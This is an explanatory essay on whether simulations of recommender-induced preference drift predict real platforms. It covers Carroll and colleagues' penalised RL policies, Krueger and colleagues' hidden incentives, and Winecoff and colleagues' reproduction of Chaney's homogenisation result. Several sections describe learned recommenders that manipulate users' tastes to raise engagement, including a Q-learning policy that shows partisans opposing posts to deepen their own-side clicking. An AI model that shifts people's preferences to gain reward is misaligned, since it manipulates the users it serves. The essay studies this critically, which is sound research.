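# Simulated preference drift in recommender systems and the evidence from real platforms

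## What a drift simulation is and what it would have to predict

A recommender system is software that picks items (videos, songs, posts, products) to show a particular person from a catalogue too large to browse. Preference drift is change over time in what that person wants. Recommendations affect what people watch and buy, and what people watch may affect what they come to like, so researchers have long suspected that recommenders cause some preference drift. Few can test this on a live platform. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) cites a lack of access to real platforms as its reason for simulating. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, point to two further problems, short observation periods and results that outsiders cannot reproduce. Much of the research therefore relies on drift simulations, computer programs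 in which artificial users and a recommender respond to each other over many rounds.

*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) defines simulation as the use of observed or synthetic data to run experiments that resemble real situations, based on assumptions about how users behave. The results of a drift simulation depend mostly on those assumptions. Simulated users change only as the programmer's rules specify, so the simulation alone can't show whether real people change that way.

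### The feedback loop

Each round of a drift simulation has four steps. First, the recommender policy, the rule for picking items based on a user's history, produces a slate, the set of items the user sees at one time. The user then chooses something from the slate. Next, the user's preferences may change. Finally, the simulation adds the choice to the history that the policy uses to build its next slate. In many simulations, the programmer also periodically retrains the policy on everything users have chosen so far. Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022) call this cycle the feedback loop in *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems*.

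The policy's objective makes a large difference. A myopic recommender maximises only the response to the next slate. A non-myopic recommender maximises engagement over many future steps, usually through reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The two differ in their discount factor, the number that sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by the discount factor raised to the power t. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of policy with the same code, using a discount factor of 0 for the myopic policy and 0.99 for the non-myopic one. At 0.99, a click 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as a click now.

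This is why much of the worry is about non-myopic policies. Suppose some tastes are easier to serve than others, because the catalogue holds more items for them or because people with strong tastes click more reliably. Moving a person toward such a taste may reduce engagement a little today but increase it much more later. Training for long-term engagement rewards that move even if no engineer intended it. A myopic policy, trained only for the next click, gets no credit for the later gain, but it can still shift tastes as a side effect by serving more of whatever the person last responded to.

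Most deployed systems have been closer to the myopic kind. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google and YouTube, described practical recommenders as largely myopic and then tested a longer-horizon method on the YouTube homepage. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from Pinterest, still found reinforcement learning scarce at that scale. In its live test on a video platform, a reinforcement learning policy raised the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81% over a conventional policy, but it planned only to the end of a session. Pinterest has since run live tests of training for later rewards, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) evaluates them by sessions, time spent and return visits. All of these tests measured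 engagement, which can rise whether or not people's tastes have changed much.

### How a simulated user chooses

The choice model is the assumed rule that links a user's preferences and a slate to the item chosen. The usual one is the logit model, which Carroll and colleagues write in this form:

P(choose x) ∝ share of x in the slate × e^(β × value of x to the user)

The probability that the user chooses an item is proportional to the item's share of the slate multiplied by e raised to the power of β times the item's value to the user. Dividing this product by its sum over all items gives the actual probability. β sets how closely the user follows their own taste. At β = 0, the user ignores taste and picks items in proportion to their share of the slate. When β is very large, the user nearly always picks the available item they value most.

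Suppose a user values cookery at 1 and football at 0. When the slate is half cookery and half football, the user picks cookery 73% of the time with β at 1 and 98% with β at 4. If the policy fills nine-tenths of the slate with football, those figures fall to 23% and 86%, even though the user's taste is the same in all four cases.

Versions of the rule differ in whether a user can decline every item. Ie and colleagues allow this by adding an empty item to every slate. Carroll and colleagues make their users pick something each time, which they concede is unrealistic.

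### How a simulated user's tastes move

The update rule is the assumed rule by which what a user sees or consumes changes the user's preferences. A simple one is:

p → p + η(x − p)

Here p is the strength of the user's interest in topic A, from 0 to 1; x is 1 if the item just consumed was about A and 0 otherwise; and η (eta) is the step size. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule of this form to represent mere exposure, the finding that people tend to like things more as they encounter them more often.

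Suppose a user consumes 100 items, all on topic A. Each item closes a fraction η of the remaining gap between the user's current interest and full interest, so (1 − η)^100 of the original gap is left at the end. If η is 0.001, the gap closes by 9.5%, and a user who began at p = 0.3 ends at about 0.37. If η is 0.01, the gap closes by 63%, and the same user ends at about 0.74.

Real users ignore most of what a recommender offers. Suppose the policy always offers topic A, but the user takes the recommendation only one time in five and otherwise follows current taste, choosing A with probability p. In those self-directed choices x equals p on average, so all the expected drift comes from the accepted recommendations. The expected gap between p and 1 now shrinks by a fraction η/5 per item, which at η = 0.01 closes about 18% of it over 100 items.

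| Step size η | Gap closed after 100 items, all on topic A | Expected gap closed if the user takes one recommendation in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 18% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 87% |

These figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements from any platform. The last row uses 0.1 because Curmei and colleagues ran their mere-exposure simulations at that setting, where a user's tastes depend almost entirely on the last few dozen items. The rule counts items rather than time, so 100 items might be an evening of short videos or two years of films.

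Laboratory psychology offers only loose guidance on the right step size. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people rated pictures of fictitious products, and each further exposure raised the rating of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03 points, so a detail of presentation changed the effect nearly sevenfold. Judging the shape of an imaginary smoke filter is also very different from having a taste in music or politics. Curmei and colleagues say their models need empirical validation before anyone applies them to a real system. The models also do not distinguish between seeing an item and consuming it.

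The form of the rule is as open as the step size. Under hedonic adaptation, which Curmei and colleagues also model, tastes return to a personal baseline whatever the policy shows. Under their version of operant conditioning, users move toward items that turned out better than expected and away from disappointing ones. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), users move toward items they already like and away from items they dislike. Under that rule, someone who mildly dislikes football and is shown it 100 times would end up disliking it more, whereas under mere exposure they would come to like it more. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users shift their tastes toward those they expect future slates to satisfy. All of these simulated users are stylised, meaning they follow a few simple rules, and the same sequence of slates can move their tastes in opposite directions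 depending on the rule.

### Four things called drift

Researchers use "drift", and related words such as "narrowing" and "homogenisation", for changes in tastes, consumption, recommendations and attitudes. Tastes are what a person wants, represented by p in the update rule. Consumption is what the person clicks, watches or buys, and recommendations are what the system puts on the slate. Attitudes are what the person believes or feels about the world, such as how warmly they regard the other political party. Only a change in tastes is preference drift as defined above.

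One of the four can easily drift without the others, even inside a simulation. In a much-cited 2018 simulation by Allison Chaney and colleagues, users' behaviour grows more alike as the recommender runs. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues rebuilt it in *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) and point out that the users' true preferences stay fixed, so taste cannot drift even though consumption does. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021), the recommendations drift towards less popular items as the run goes on, even for users who favour popular ones.

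Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. Their simulated users take a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves. Each user's consumption grew less varied over time at every probability tested, from 0 to 1. At 0 nobody takes a recommendation, so the recommender cannot cause the narrowing in those runs. A more likely cause is the rule for unaided choice, under which 40% of the items a user considers are ones that user has often chosen before. Without the runs at 0, a reader could easily have attributed all of the narrowing to the recommender.

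Attitudes are the least like what most of these simulations model. A person may watch more political video because it plays next, yet keep the same opinion of the politicians in it. So a platform study that finds no change in political attitudes does not refute a simulation about tastes, and finding a change in viewing is not enough to confirm one.

### What would count as a correct prediction

A simulation can match a real platform to different degrees. At a minimum, it could correctly predict whether users' tastes move toward what the policy serves, away from it, or not at all. It could also correctly rank policies by how much drift they cause. The hardest thing to predict is how far tastes move over a given period of use.

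The worked example shows why these grades differ in difficulty. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.01 changes the size of the drift more than sixfold but leaves its direction the same. The ranking also stays the same, since a user who consumes only topic A still drifts further than one who takes a fifth of the recommendations. An engineer might therefore still be able to use a simulation with a badly wrong step size to find out which of two policies disturbs tastes less, but not whether the disturbance is large enough to matter. A wrong form of update rule is worse, because it can make the predicted direction wrong as well.

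Carroll and colleagues trained a model to estimate users' tastes from records of slates and choices, then used it to evaluate two non-myopic policies, one of which was penalised during training for shifting tastes. One of their measures scores the items users chose against their initial tastes, so a low score means their tastes have moved a long way. The true scores were −0.08 for the unpenalised policy and 6.21 for the penalised one, while the model's estimates were 1.28 and 5.57. The model ranked the policies correctly but underestimated the difference between them by about a third. The "true" scores also came from simulated users, so the test shows that a model can estimate the behaviour of another program, which is much easier than estimating a person's.

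A prediction of drift also needs a baseline, because people's tastes change even without a recommender. The drift a policy causes is the difference between how tastes change under it and how they would have changed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use random slates as the baseline and acknowledge that these only approximate having no recommender.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. For a drift simulation, that means on a real platform. Calibration, which is setting a simulation's parameters so that its output matches observed data, can improve external validity. Winecoff and colleagues give the example of a physical model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s. The Corps tuned the model's pumps to measurements from the bay and used it to evaluate a proposed dam. The model indicated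 that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do disastrous ecological damage downstream. The equivalent for a drift simulation would be to measure η, β and the rate at which people accept recommendations, and fit the program to them. Barlacchi and colleagues partly do this. They take the number of items each user picks per day and each user's appetite for new items from real records, but set the acceptance rate by hand.

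Even a well-fitted simulation can fail when the policy changes, and it is usually meant to predict the effects of such a change. Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini (2021), writing from the travel site Booking.com in *Simulations in Recommender Systems*, describe the same problem with evaluations based on past records, which work reasonably only when the new policy resembles the one that collected the data. They add that live experiments also have limited external validity, because conditions on a platform keep shifting. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns against claiming real-world success on the basis of success in simulation. Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, suggests the more modest use of varying a simulation's assumptions to see whether the result survives. Getting each assumption exactly right matters less if the result holds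 across the whole plausible range, but the result is tentative if a small change overturns it.

Carroll and colleagues see simulated drift as enough of a warning that designers should estimate and limit a policy's effect on tastes before deploying it. Winecoff and colleagues see many simulations as tests of an idea, which can show that a mechanism could produce an outcome but cannot forecast what a given platform will do. A third view is that people's own tastes outweigh the recommender's influence. Its supporters can cite audits of real systems, which, as Curmei and colleagues note, do not find the strong extremism or polarization that theoretical models imply.

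## The case that simulated drift warns of real drift

On this view, choosing a recommender also means choosing how to change its users. Earlier studies found that changing the content people were shown affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences, and Carroll and colleagues infer from this that any policy will shift tastes to some degree. Ordinary engagement figures would not reveal the shift, because they would look good even if a policy completely replaced someone's tastes, as long as the person kept clicking. Carroll and colleagues therefore want designers to judge before launch whether a policy's likely shift is acceptable and, if necessary, to train the policy to cause less of it. As of 2022, they wrote, nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

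### The incentive argument

Much of the worry about long-horizon training comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Carroll's co-authors. In 2019 he warned that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning could learn to change people's interests and beliefs as well as cater to them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Bob dislikes conspiracy content, but as a conspiracy theorist he would like it. The system scores each item by how Bob rates it at the time. The first conspiracy item scores −100 and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. A policy that maximizes only the next score never shows him the first item, but one that maximizes the total over three steps does, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

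They also prove a more general result for a simplified user with two possible sets of tastes. Suppose one action can move the user from the first set to the second, and the user can never move back. If the average engagement achievable after the move is higher than the best average achievable without it, then any policy that is optimal over a long enough horizon will make the move. The proof relies on the change being permanent. Under hedonic adaptation, where tastes return to a personal baseline, the policy would have to keep giving up engagement to move the user, and the theorem does not apply.

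Shortening a recommender's horizon is an unreliable safeguard because it removes some kinds of influence and encourages others. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a myopic policy favours it, while a policy with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2024 that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

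### How the 2022 simulation works

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation reduces each user's taste and each item to a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Users' tastes start clustered around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. Items are spread evenly around the circle, so no taste has more matching items than another.

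The parameter β, which sets how consistently users follow their own taste, varies around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees. The choice rule implies that a user shown an even mix of everything would get an average value of about 0.45 per choice at 80 degrees and about 0.86 at 270 degrees. A policy rewarded for engagement therefore gains by moving people from 130 degrees to 270, more than a third of the way around the circle.

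Tastes move by a rule adapted from a 2021 economic theory of chosen preferences by B. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. The idea is that people partly choose what to like, and lean toward tastes they expect will be easy to satisfy. Each step has two parts:

- **Expectation.** The user guesses what future slates will contain by cubing the proportions in the current slate and rescaling them. Someone who sees 60% cookery and 40% football comes to expect about 77% cookery.
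- **Adjustment.** The user scores each possible new taste by the value they expect from future items. The score puts a weight of 0.9 on how those items rate under the present taste and 0.1 on how they rate under the new one. Tastes with higher scores are more likely to become the user's next taste.

Under this rule, seeing a slate is enough to move someone, whatever they pick from it.

### Learning drift from slates and choices

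Carroll and colleagues then asked whether a model could recover this drift from the data a platform would have. They generated 10,000 records, each ten steps long, and used 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Each record contained the slates shown to a user and the user's choices, but not the user's tastes.

The model was a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. From a user's history, it estimates the probability of each taste the user might have next. The choice model converts those probabilities into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training then adjusts the network to make the user's actual pick more probable. Choices depend on tastes, so a network that tracks how tastes change will predict choices better. To forecast the effects of a new policy, the researchers generate a slate with that policy, draw a simulated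 choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat.

An existing user's tastes may already reflect years of recommendations from an older policy, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second network to infer what the user wanted at the start from their later choices. A third network estimates how that user's tastes would have developed under a different policy. These reconstructions were somewhat less accurate than the forward predictions.

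The forward predictions came close to those of a benchmark that knew the true rules, but two things made the task easier than it would be on a platform. First, the network had the correct choice model. A moderately wrong model did little harm, but a worse one produced larger errors. Second, the records contained much random variation. Half came from a policy that picked at random among slates concentrated on different parts of the circle, and half from a policy that showed an even mix 80% of the time. Platforms seldom randomise on that scale, and it is hard to tell from their logs whether past choices changed a person or only reflect a stable taste. The same problem affects *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix.

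### What the scores mean

The main results compare four policies. Two were ordinary, one myopic and one trained by reinforcement learning (RL), and two had a penalty for shifting users' tastes. Each figure is the total value of the items a user chose during a run, averaged over 1,000 runs. A ten-step run could score at most 10 in each of the first three rows.

| Value of chosen items, judged by | Myopic | RL | Penalised myopic | Penalised RL |
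|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary RL policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. The items users chose under it scored −0.08 on average by their initial tastes, which means they were worth roughly nothing to those users as they began. The same items scored −1.09 by the tastes the users would have had after spending the same time with random slates, which means they would have mildly disliked them.

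The myopic policy also changed people's tastes a lot, since it scores 5.71 when judged by their current tastes but 1.99 when judged by their initial ones. This drift was a side effect, so the warning also applies to the nearly myopic systems that most platforms have used.

Adding the three scores gives 9.69 for the myopic policy and 6.33 for the RL policy, which is why Carroll and colleagues say the RL policy is 35% worse. The sum involves a value judgement, because it gives two-thirds of the weight to tastes that the user has left behind or never developed. The penalised RL policy's score of 16.05 is also less impressive than it looks, because Carroll and colleagues trained that policy to maximise this same sum.

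The penalty's effect on engagement is easier to interpret. Engagement under RL fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably consider it large. The items people chose under the penalised RL policy also suited their original tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so the policy may serve people poorly if they have sincerely changed their minds. The penalised myopic policy did better than the ordinary myopic one on every measure, including engagement, although Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

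They also trained a penalised RL policy entirely against the learned network before testing it on the original simulated users. It scored 15.52, close to the 16.05 of the policy trained directly on those users. This is the most encouraging result for the method, because a company could do the same without exposing anyone to a half-trained policy. However, the network understated the difference between the two RL policies, mainly because it overestimated the sum for the ordinary RL policy, the one that most needed flagging, by 41%. It underestimated the penalised policy's sum by only 7%. One likely reason is that a policy that pushes users toward unusual tastes also produces histories unlike those in the training records.

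These numbers are not evidence that real people drift, because the study assumed the pull toward 270 degrees. Carroll and colleagues put the two attractive regions on the circle to demonstrate the incentive, and they say they chose a setup in which an RL system would act on it. They add that real settings may lack that property and that they cannot guarantee their results would carry over to real users. The experiments tested whether a network could detect the simulated drift from slates and choices, and whether a penalty could reduce it.

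### Natural drift as a baseline

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would make the comparison with a person who knows about every item in the catalogue and can choose freely among them. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use random slates instead and call the resulting drift natural. In their simulation, natural drift runs toward the region around 80 degrees, while the RL policy drives people to the other region. A policy that kept everyone at 130 degrees would therefore also interfere.

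On a real platform, random slates would be a strange substitute for life without a recommender. Many people would abandon a video site that offered them random uploads and turn to search, friends or television. Random slates also reproduce the mix of videos in the catalogue, so if 70% of a site's videos are about football, the "natural" diet is 70% football.

By 2024 Carroll and colleagues were using a policy that takes no action as their comparison, and had become more doubtful about natural drift as a target. People's tastes can develop badly without software, and a system that aims only at those tastes isn't designed to help people do better. The 2024 paper compares eight possible objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable behaviour. This weakens the proposal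 to penalise drift, since a designer must first make a partly ethical decision about which drift is bad.

### Drift without reinforcement learning

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a change in training method alone could increase drift. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. A news recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Its users can become easier to predict because some people leave or because the preferences of those who stay change. Only the change in preferences is preference drift.

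The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender put an article at the top of the page for one type of user, those users became more interested in similar articles. Their loyalty to the site also changed, depending on how much they liked the article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks.

Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training. In the latter, they ran 20 copies of the recommender, each with its own users, and every ten steps the most accurate copies overwrote the least accurate. Over 20 trials, users' interests shifted faster and further with population-based training than with ordinary training. The mix of users also changed faster, and it typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. The additional shift in interests appeared only among recommenders that were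 more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training.

Krueger and colleagues emphasise that shift is built into this environment, because interest in whatever tops the page always rises. They base that rule on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people judge a claim more accurate if they have seen it before. That finding is about beliefs, so applying it to interests requires assuming that people who believe a headline will want more like it.

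The comparison between the two training methods is more informative than the drift itself. Both aimed for accurate prediction, but the one that selected among copies favoured those whose users had become easier to predict. Companies do something loosely similar when they try several models on live traffic and keep the winner, so a recommender designed to be myopic may still be part of a process that favours longer-term effects. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in a stripped-down game with the discount factor set to 0, so that only immediate reward counted. Under specially arranged starting conditions, it still settled into mostly giving up immediate reward for later reward in 10 of 30 runs.

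### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender of political content that makes 30 recommendations per run, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the rest. When a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, the program multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%.

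Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning policy on these users. It spent roughly the first quarter of a run identifying which side a user was on, showed mostly opposing posts in the second quarter, and then switched to the user's own side for the second half. For the strong-left user, this can gain more clicks than it loses. Seven opposing posts lose about 2.1 expected clicks, but if they raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%, the last 15 posts bring in 5.25 additional clicks. That would require each opposing post to raise the rate by about 9%. The centrist user, whom no post could change, mostly received centrist posts. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

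The simulation showed drift in users' probability of clicking on posts from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably and describe the result as polarization. The program models a taste for partisan posts but not how users feel about the other side.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the run and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks. It collected similar reward. They find this alarming because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a milder one would have done nearly as well. The result can also be read as reassuring, because if manipulation earns so little extra even in a simulation built to reward it, a real system might never detect the gain.

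### From an incentive to drift on a platform

All three groups distinguish an incentive from its effects. Krueger and colleagues say that a training method may not reveal an existing incentive to the learner, and that the learner may not pursue it even if the method does. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" when a recommender could gain by changing the user, but say this is necessary, not sufficient, for tampering to occur. Their test for actual tampering is whether the policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This comparison is simple in a simulation but extremely hard on a platform, because nobody can train a system on users it cannot influence.

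The inference from an incentive in a model to drift on a platform needs at least five premises:

1. Recommendations change what people want, and the change lasts long enough to affect later choices.
2. Some tastes produce more engagement than others, by enough to repay the cost of moving people toward them.
3. Training counts rewards far enough ahead to include that gain.
4. Training can find the strategy in noisy data about an enormous catalogue.
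5. Nothing else cancels the effect, such as users who resist or leave.

The programmers built the first two premises into all three simulations. Testing whether those premises hold for real users requires empirical evidence, which further simulations of the same kind cannot provide.

Evidence on the reward horizon is mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning component that YouTube tested around 2019, with a reward horizon of 4 to 10 hours and reported effects on watch time below 1%. A policy with that horizon isn't rewarded for engagement it produces next month. But a user can watch hundreds of short videos in ten hours, so the horizon rules out an incentive to change users' tastes only if tastes change slowly.

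The simulated recommenders could find the strategy easily because they had few options. Carroll and colleagues' policies chose among six types of slate, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's policy chose among three sources, whereas the YouTube system had to learn from sparse data about millions of possible items. Kasirzadeh and Evans also deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, because the deep neural network versions suited to industrial scale offer no such guarantee. Their experiment therefore shows that the best policy in their setting was manipulative, but not that a large system would find such a policy.

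Users in these simulations also never decide that a feed is bad for them and start ignoring it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately skip some recommendations to protect their existing preferences. Under certain conditions, recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on those users' opinions. This work is also theoretical, so it shows that the prediction depends on user behavior but provides no evidence of how real users behave.

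Doubts about the reward horizon and the search apply only to drift that a system produces because drift increases its reward. A myopic policy can also shift tastes by accident, as it did in Carroll and colleagues' results, and the first premise is nearly enough to support that possibility. The warning about accidental drift is therefore better supported than the warning that a recommender could learn to manipulate people. But its prediction is weaker, because accidental drift could go in many directions and partly cancel out across users, whereas an incentive would push consistently toward whichever tastes yield the most reward.

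The simulations give designers a good reason to look for drift and a rough method for finding it. They give much less support to Kasirzadeh and Evans's advice to be significantly cautious about deploying reinforcement learning recommenders until protected versions exist. That advice depends on how likely and how large the harm is, and simulations of five invented users don't provide an estimate of either.

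### Tests on real users

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied Carroll and colleagues' method to real users, although companies could have run such tests privately. No test could compare a forecast of drift with users' actual tastes, because tastes are not directly observable, so Carroll and colleagues suggest checking predicted behaviour instead. A company could train the network on records from before a past change of policy, forecast what users would choose under the new policy, and compare the forecast with their actual choices. A bad match would show that the network's forecasts of drift were not ready for use. Even a good match would not prove that the network had the tastes right, because different tastes can produce the same choices.

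## The case that a simulation tests an idea and forecasts nothing

Winecoff and colleagues argue in their 2021 position paper that many simulations are experiments on a model and aren't meant to match real users. The researcher changes one part of the model, keeps the rest the same and sees what happens.

### Models that predict and models that isolate a cause

The Army Corps built its model of San Francisco Bay to predict the effects of one particular dam, so the model had to behave like the real bay. Winecoff and colleagues contrast it with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is nothing like a real city. Schelling's simulated residents belong to two groups and move when too few of their neighbours are from their own group. That preference alone is enough to divide the neighbourhoods, in patterns that resemble real ones but don't match them exactly. The model shows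 that a preference for similar neighbours could produce segregation, but not how much of the segregation in an actual city came from that preference rather than from income or discrimination.

Realism improves a model built to forecast but can spoil one built to test an idea. Adding rents, schools and landlords to Schelling's model would make it look more like a city but make it harder to tell which of them had divided the residents. Winecoff and colleagues think many recommender simulations resemble Schelling's model, and they want researchers to judge them like laboratory experiments. The simulations would need clearly defined variables, shared measures and enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Winecoff and colleagues think much of the literature would not meet these standards.

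This argument doesn't rule out forecasting with a calibrated model like the bay model. But none of the drift simulations described so far uses an update rule measured in real people.

### Four simulations that seem to disagree

Winecoff and colleagues compare four simulations of the filter bubble, the idea that recommenders show people an ever narrower range of content matching what they already like.

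In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), the preprint of their much-cited 2018 paper, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, each consuming one new item per step. Users had a good idea of what they would like, but an item's position in the list strongly affected their choices. The second item had to look about 74% better than the first to be chosen over it. When the recommender retrained at every step, users' consumption became more alike than it would have under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. When it trained only once, the effect was mild and soon faded. The results held for other ways of weighting position.

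In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Masoud Mansoury and colleagues started their simulation from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. Over 20 rounds, simulated users accepted films with a probability that depended only on each film's place in the list of recommendations. Users' mixes of genres moved steadily away from their starting points. Men's and women's mixes also converged. Women's changed more, probably because men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings. Mansoury and colleagues state that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

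*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose tastes change. In its leading example, clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it, and seeing the item without clicking lowers that interest. The paper proves that if interest tends to rise further once it is high and fall further once it is low, it eventually reaches an extreme for any item the system keeps showing. The recommender policy affects only how fast this happens. In the paper's simulation, policies that knew the user's interests exactly were the fastest, and random recommendations were the slowest. These results follow almost entirely from the assumption that interest reinforces itself, which would not hold under hedonic adaptation, where tastes return to a baseline.

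Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, wanted to explain a 2014 finding by Nguyen and colleagues that people's film consumption on MovieLens narrowed over time even without recommendations. Their simulated users differ in how much they dislike risk, and consuming one item changes what they expect of other items. Without recommendations, these users' consumption narrows. Recommendations counteract that narrowing but make users' consumption more alike.

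| Simulation | What can change in the user | Main measure of narrowing | Effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Consumption only | Overlap between the items that pairs of users consumed | Makes users more alike than ideal recommendations would |
| *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* | Consumption only | Change in each user's genre mix, and the gap between men's and women's mixes | Shifts users' profiles and brings the two groups together |
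| Jiang and colleagues | Tastes | Distance between a user's current and initial interests | Speeds up or slows down a change that comes from the user |
| Aridor and colleagues | Beliefs about items | Distance between the items one user consumes at consecutive steps | Widens each user's range but makes users more alike |

Winecoff and colleagues warn against using psychology to explain why the simulations disagree about whether the algorithm or its users are to blame. Users have built-in biases only in the two simulations where the blame falls on users, but the simulations also differ in their items, choice models, recommenders and measures, any of which could explain the results. Jiang and colleagues' measure isn't strictly about narrowing, since a user who came to love everything would also score as having moved a long way.

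Some of the disagreement disappears once variety within each person's listening is separated from overlap between people. Suppose Ann listens to four jazz songs and Ben to four metal songs. A recommender then leads each of them to replace two songs with the same two pop hits. Each now hears two genres instead of one, but they also share two of the six songs they play between them, when before they shared none. A researcher who looked only at individual variety would report that the recommender broadened taste, while one who looked only at overlap would report that it homogenised them. Aridor and colleagues also measured overlap between users, much as Chaney and colleagues did, and on that measure the two simulations agree.

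The problem extends well beyond these four. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders, online sharing and opinion change. Twelve used custom code, and the 15 studies were very inconsistent in what they measured.

### How one line of code reversed a finding

Winecoff and colleagues learned how much a measure can matter when they rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' simulation. They worked from the detailed published description and did not ask for the original code. Reproducing this simulation and one other still took them months of trial and error.

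The simulation runs 10 steps of random recommendations, then 90 steps in which the recommender retrains each time. To measure homogenisation, Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the most similar other user. For each pair they calculate the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. They then subtract the same pair's index under the ideal recommender. A positive result means the recommender made the pair more alike than perfect recommendations would have.

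Chaney and colleagues judge which users are "most similar" by the algorithm's estimate of their tastes, which changes whenever the algorithm retrains. Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed they should use the users' true tastes, which the programmer knows and which never change in this simulation. The two versions differed by one line of code out of hundreds.

With pairs based on true tastes, two standard algorithms made users *less* alike than the ideal recommender did: matrix factorisation, which infers tastes from patterns in everyone's choices, and content filtering, which matches item attributes to a user's profile. With pairs based on the algorithm's estimates, every recommender except the random one made users *more* alike than the ideal one did. The results are averages over 400 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

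More likely, the two versions compare different people. Suppose Ana and Bea have nearly the same taste, but the algorithm's estimate puts Ana closest to Carl. Ideal recommendations would give Ana and Bea almost the same films, and Carl different ones. The algorithm instead gives Ana and Carl almost the same films, and Bea different ones. A researcher who pairs Ana with Bea would correctly report that the algorithm drives similar people apart, while one who pairs her with Carl would correctly report, from the same run, that it pushes different people together.

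The reversal affects Chaney and colleagues' claim about users and their closest neighbours, which depends on the disputed line, but not their claim about users in general. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and every recommender except the random one still made users more alike than the ideal one did. Using Chaney and colleagues' measure, Lucherini and colleagues got qualitatively similar results, including much stronger homogenisation with repeated training.

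That second claim would also be hard to check on a real platform. A company can only estimate its customers' true tastes, so it cannot pair customers by those tastes, and it has no ideal recommender to use as a benchmark.

### Does failing in a simulation count against a system?

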